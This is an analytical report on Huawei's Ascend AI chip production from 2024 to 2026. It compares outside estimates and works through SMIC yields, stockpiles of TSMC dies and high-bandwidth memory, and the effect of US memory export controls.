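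If the cores were still their old size, 25 of them would cover only about a fifth of the 910B die, so most defects would land elsewhere. Counting dies with bad cores as good would therefore raise the yield from 20 percent to only about 28 percent, even if Huawei could tolerate any defect in a core. Reaching 40 percent would probably require larger cores or ways of working around defects in other parts of the die.

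The formula also makes CSET's first explanation for the missing cores less likely. At 0.24 defects per cm², a core of 5.7 mm² has a 1.4 percent chance of being faulty, so a die with 32 cores would have fewer than one faulty core on average. Real defects tend to cluster, but they are still very unlikely to have disabled at least seven cores on every chip. For the same reason, few 25-core dies would have five faulty cores, so Huawei probably switched off some working cores to make its 20-core models.

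Huawei later chose smaller dies for the Ascend 950 of 2026, which has two of about 400 mm² each. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably did this to improve yield, because the 950 depends much more on SMIC than the 910C did. At the defect density calculated above, the smaller dies would give Huawei nearly twice as much working silicon from each wafer.

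## How many Ascend chips Huawei produced from 2024 to 2026

CSET expected SMIC's low yields and scarce 7 nm capacity, which Huawei's phones also needed, to limit the supply of Ascend chips in the short term. Huawei publishes no production figures, and outside estimates for 2025 alone range from 200,000 to 805,000 chips. The higher estimates depend on dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea, neither of which CSET factored in. By 2026, memory had become the main limit on supply.

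### From wafers to chips

In early 2025, CSIS put SMIC's 7 nm output at 20,000 wafers a month. A wafer holds about 80 of the 910B's dies, of which about 20 percent work fully (the disputed yield figure discussed above). How many of the wafers go to Ascend chips isn't public, so the following calculation simply assumes 10 percent:

20,000 wafers × 80 dies × 20% yield × 10% share × 12 months = 384,000 dies a year

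The 910C needs two dies, and about three quarters of the chips survive packaging. That leaves 144,000 910Cs a year.

The estimate depends heavily on the share of wafers assumed to go to Ascend chips. Raising that share from 10 to 50 percent would give 720,000 910Cs, while keeping it at 10 percent and doubling the yield to 40 percent would give 288,000.

Huawei's phone production is a good reason to expect a low share. The standard formula that gives 80 Ascend dies per wafer gives about 460 for a phone processor the size of the Kirin 9020. At the 50 to 70 percent yield that CSIS reports for phone chips, SMIC can make 230 to 320 phone processors from one wafer, or six finished 910Cs. Epoch AI says that Huawei's phones ship in the tens of millions. If 40 million of them a year needed 7 nm processors, they would use about 12,000 wafers a month, well over half of what SMIC was making.

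Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis agreed that phone chips made better business sense for SMIC, but they thought this could change quickly. Other Chinese phone makers can still order processors from TSMC, so China wouldn't run short of phones if Huawei made fewer, but Huawei would lose phone sales. Huawei also needs 7 nm wafers for laptops, data centers and telecom equipment, as CSIS pointed out, and SMIC has other customers.

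SMIC's capacity was growing. According to CSIS, it had enough lithography machines for 85,000 advanced wafers a month across two factories, including its 14 nm lines, but it lacked American equipment for etching, deposition and inspection. Two other Chinese chipmakers, SiEn and Pensun, had bought such equipment legally by saying they would make only older kinds of chips, and Huawei had more at a factory in Dongguan. By early 2025 they had moved the machines to SMIC, which then aimed for 50,000 7 nm wafers a month by the end of the year. Patel and colleagues similarly estimated 45,000, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They also reported that Huawei was building its own factories.

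With 50,000 wafers a month, the 10 percent share would give 360,000 910Cs a year, and the whole capacity would give 3.6 million. Patel and colleagues wrote that Huawei could get "millions of Ascend die per month" from at most 20,000 wafers a month. That is impossible, because 20,000 wafers hold only 1.6 million dies, including defective ones. Millions per year would be consistent with that many wafers.

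### The stock of TSMC dies

Huawei didn't have to wait for SMIC, because it had dies that TSMC had unknowingly made for it. Patel and colleagues put the total at more than 2.9 million, while CSIS reported more than 2 million. SMIC would need five to eight years to make that many at 384,000 dies a year. After packaging losses, the stock was enough for 750,000 to 1.1 million 910Cs.

Huawei's stock of 2.9 million TSMC dies may even have been enough for everything it shipped in 2024 and 2025. The SemiAnalysis estimates for those years add up to about 1.3 million chips containing roughly 2 million dies. If a quarter of the chips failed in packaging, Huawei would have used 2.6 million dies, still less than the stock. SMIC certainly made some of the dies, but Huawei could have reached this output without them, so the output figures are poor evidence that SMIC had solved its manufacturing problems.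 Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC stock to run out by about June 2026.

### The 910C

Most of this stock went into a chip that CSET thought Huawei had scaled back. The chip's listed core count had been cut from 50 to 24, and CSET concluded from this that Huawei had planned to double the 910B's performance but then settled for matching it.

The 910C that reached customers in 2025 has two 910B dies and did double the performance. Caixin Global (2025) reports that a system with 384 of these chips delivers 300 petaflops. That works out to about 780 TFLOPS per chip, close to twice the 384 TFLOPS calculated earlier for a 910B with 24 cores. Huawei may never have dropped the plan, if the later documents listed the cores on each die instead of the whole chip. It could also have dropped the plan and revived it once it had a large stock of TSMC dies.

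The chip's theoretical peak of 780 TFLOPS is 79 percent of the H100's. According to CSIS, DeepSeek reportedly found that the chip delivered about 60 percent of the H100's performance when running models and was unattractive for training them.

In September 2025, Huawei's Xu Zhijun said that customers had deployed more than 300 of the 384-chip systems, according to China Business News' *Building the world's strongest computing power, Huawei's Xu Zhijun discusses chip progress* (2025). Those systems contain at least 115,000 of the 910C chips. Huawei also sells the 910C in smaller servers, so the total was higher, but this minimum alone doesn't rule out any of the estimates for 2025.

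### Estimates by year

The *Financial Times* reported 200,000 Ascend chips for 2024 and a plan for 400,000 in 2025. The Japanese bank Mizuho expected 700,000 for 2025. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* repeats Bloomberg's figure for 2026, which covers only the 910C. All numbers for 2026 are still plans or forecasts, since the year isn't over.

| Year | Source | Chips | Kind of figure | What it covers |
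|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | *Financial Times* | 200,000 | After the fact | Ascend chips |
| 2024 | Patel and colleagues | 507,000 | After the fact | All Ascends, mostly 910Bs |
| 2025 | US Commerce Department | At most 200,000 | Forecast | Ascend chips |
| 2025 | *Financial Times* | 400,000 | Plan | Ascend chips |
| 2025 | Mizuho | 700,000 | Forecast | Ascend chips |
| 2025 | Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | Forecast | All Ascends, including 653,000 910Cs |
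| 2025 | Epoch AI | 800,000 | After the fact | All Ascends |
| 2026 | Patel and colleagues | 250,000–300,000 | Forecast | 910Cs with Chinese-made memory |
| 2026 | Bloomberg | 600,000 | Plan | 910Cs only |
| 2026 | Epoch AI | 1.5 million | Forecast | 910Cs and both Ascend 950s |

The source of the dies probably explains much of the spread in the 2025 estimates. The Commerce Department's ceiling of 200,000 is plausible as an estimate of what SMIC could support by itself, and it isn't far from the 144,000 calculated above. The estimates of 700,000 and more make sense only with TSMC's dies or a much larger share of SMIC's wafers. It is unclear whether the department left out TSMC's dies on purpose.

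The figures are confusing partly because some count chips and others count dies. The 805,000 chips in the SemiAnalysis estimate contain about 1.46 million dies, because most of them are 910Cs, which have two dies each. Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned up to 1.6 million dies for 2026, of which 1.2 million would go into the 600,000 910Cs.

Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis give nearly identical figures for 2025, but these only partly confirm each other, because Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis data for parts of its model and both start from the same stock of 13 million memory stacks.

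Huawei's revenue provides a separate check on the production estimates, and it is more consistent with the lower ones. Tom's Hardware reported that Huawei expected $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. The 2025 figure works out to about $9,400 per chip if Huawei sold 800,000 chips that year, or about $19,000 if it sold 400,000. The second figure is closer to the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumes for the newer 950DT. But the reported revenue may exclude chips that Huawei installed in its own cloud, and Huawei may not have sold all the chips produced in 2025 that year.

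McGuire appears to have assigned one of these forecasts to the wrong year. He credited SemiAnalysis with predicting 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025, limited by a memory shortage, but its September 2025 article gives 805,000 for that year and 250,000 to 300,000 for 2026. As a result, he described 800,000 chips in 2025 as double the highest public estimate, although SemiAnalysis had published nearly the same number as its main estimate three months earlier. His conclusion doesn't depend on the mistake, because he calculated that even with 800,000 chips, Huawei would produce only about 5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025.

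Epoch AI reached a similar result for 2026. Huawei's 1.5 million chips would be about a quarter of Nvidia's 5.9 million, but they would have the computing power of only 880,000 H100s, less than 4 percent of the 23 million H100 equivalents for Nvidia's chips.

### How memory became the main limit

On December 2, 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced controls on selling high-bandwidth memory to China, with full compliance due by December 31. As CSIS noted, news of the plan had leaked in August, which gave Chinese buyers months to stock up. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung supplied 11.4 million stacks, 7 million of them in the month between the announcement and the deadline. Other suppliers brought the total to 13 million.

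A 910C needs eight stacks, so 13 million would be enough for about 1.6 million chips if Huawei got them all and none failed in packaging. Epoch AI estimated how many were left at the start of 2026:

- Huawei received about 80 percent of the stock, or 10.4 million stacks.
- It used about 1.5 million for 300,000 910Bs, which have four stacks each, and 6.1 million for 610,000 910Cs. These amounts allow for a fifth of the chips failing in packaging.
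- The remaining 2.8 million stacks were enough for another 280,000 910Cs.

Epoch AI and Bloomberg differ mainly on how many 910Cs Huawei finished in 2025. Bloomberg's sources described 600,000 910Cs in 2026 as roughly double the 2025 output, which implies about 300,000, half of Epoch AI's number. By the same arithmetic, if Huawei made only 300,000 in 2025, it would have had 5.9 million memory stacks left, enough for 590,000 910Cs in 2026. Both accounts therefore imply about 900,000 910Cs over the two years, not counting any made with smuggled memory.

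China continued to receive some high-bandwidth memory after the deadline. Patel and colleagues reported that two distributors, CoAsia Electronics and Faraday, had supplied it attached to nonfunctional chips. Epoch AI estimated the amount of memory from the distributors' unusually high revenue and added 150,000 910Cs to its 2026 forecast based on that estimate, which it treated as speculative.

In trade talks, China asked the United States to relax the memory controls, but did not ask for more access to TSMC or for lithography machines. Patel and colleagues took this as a sign that Beijing also saw memory as the bottleneck. They expected SMIC to have enough capacity by the end of 2025, while ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's main maker of working memory, was only starting to produce high-bandwidth memory. They forecast that CXMT would make about 2 million stacks in 2026, which they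 estimated would be enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs.

### The Ascend 950PR and the 2026 forecast

Huawei's main way around the shortage was the 950PR, a chip that probably doesn't use high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI thinks it uses something close to LPDDR, a slower and cheaper type of memory that CXMT could already make in large amounts. A purported photograph of the chip supports this, because the memory modules seem to sit too far from the logic dies to be high-bandwidth memory. The chip's bandwidth is also only half that of the 910C.

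Huawei's Xu, however, said that all the new Ascends would have high-bandwidth memory designed by Huawei, according to Fortune (2025). The two accounts may not fully conflict, since Epoch AI says that CXMT could have built a custom hybrid for Huawei. The production estimate depends on whether the 950PR needs the same scarce memory stacks as other chips, and its low bandwidth suggests that it doesn't.

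The 950PR makes up half of Epoch AI's forecast for 2026:

| Chip | Memory | Units |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Probably similar to LPDDR | 750,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled Samsung stacks, with smuggling in 2025 having saved some of the stock | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese-made stacks | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled stacks | 80,000 |

Huawei is likely to keep making the 910C because the old Samsung memory stacks are too small and slow for the 950DT. Only 240,000 of the chips use Chinese-made stacks, which is close to the SemiAnalysis forecast of 300,000. The two figures are close partly by coincidence, because Epoch AI expects Huawei to get fewer stacks than SemiAnalysis did, but each 950DT needs only four. Almost all of the difference between 300,000 and 1.5 million comes from old stock, smuggling and the 950PR.

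Epoch AI notes that the *Wall Street Journal* also reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. Xu's comments in September make that number look somewhat optimistic. He said that the supply of the 950PR was "not very large" and that systems with the 950DT were still in testing, according to a transcript that the Chinese outlet 芯智讯 (2026) published as *徐直军：华为昇腾中国份额已超英伟达*. To reach Epoch AI's figure of 320,000 950DTs, Huawei would have to produce most of them in the last months of the year.

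### What Huawei could have made without the shortage

Patel and colleagues also estimated how many chips Huawei would have produced if it had had enough memory for all the dies it could get. Output would have been 1.175 million chips instead of 805,000 in 2025, and more than 5 million 910Cs instead of 300,000 in 2026. They concluded that the controls were working.

The 2026 figure depends on large assumptions about SMIC's yield and the share of its wafers used for Ascend dies. If 60,000 wafers a month all went to Ascend dies, a 20 percent yield would give only 4.3 million 910Cs a year. At a 40 percent yield, Huawei would need 58 percent of the wafers to reach 5 million. With a 20 percent yield and half the wafers, the total would be about 2.2 million. Without the memory shortage, yield and competition with phone chips would again have determined how many chips Huawei could make, as CSET had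 expected.

SemiAnalysis's prediction of 300,000 chips now looks too low, because it left out the 950PR and assumed Huawei would have run out of foreign memory. If Epoch AI's 1.5 million is about right, the memory controls reduced Huawei's 2026 production by less than SemiAnalysis predicted. The controls also made many of the chips worse by pushing Huawei toward slower memory for the 950PR.

SemiAnalysis had predicted that Nvidia and AMD would face practically no competition in China once the stockpiled memory ran out. But in September 2026, Xu said that, in the data that can be counted, Ascend's share of the Chinese market had passed Nvidia's (梁卡尔, *华为轮值董事长*, 2026). Li had earlier described the two companies as level in *Huawei matches Nvidia in China's AI chip market*, citing the research firm Bernstein.

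Huawei's claim is plausible, but it is weak evidence of how many chips the company makes. A company's market share also rises when a competitor sells less, and ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) reported in June that Nvidia was selling less in China. Nvidia had received US licenses to sell its H200 in China by March, but regulatory obstacles were holding up shipments, according to Tom's Hardware. "Data that can be counted" presumably also excludes smuggled Nvidia chips.

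In the same interview, Xu said that Huawei was selling as many chips as it could make, which Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, called a candid admission. Xu expected the worldwide shortage of AI chips to last until about 2029, and perhaps longer in China. Liao Heng, the chief scientist of Huawei's chip subsidiary HiSilicon, said that six or seven Chinese labs would be training very large models over the next two years, and that this work required clusters of roughly 200,000 chips. One cluster for each lab would take 1.2 to 1.4 million chips, nearly all of Epoch AI's forecast for 2026. Only 320,000 of the forecast chips are 950DTs, which Huawei designed mainly for training.
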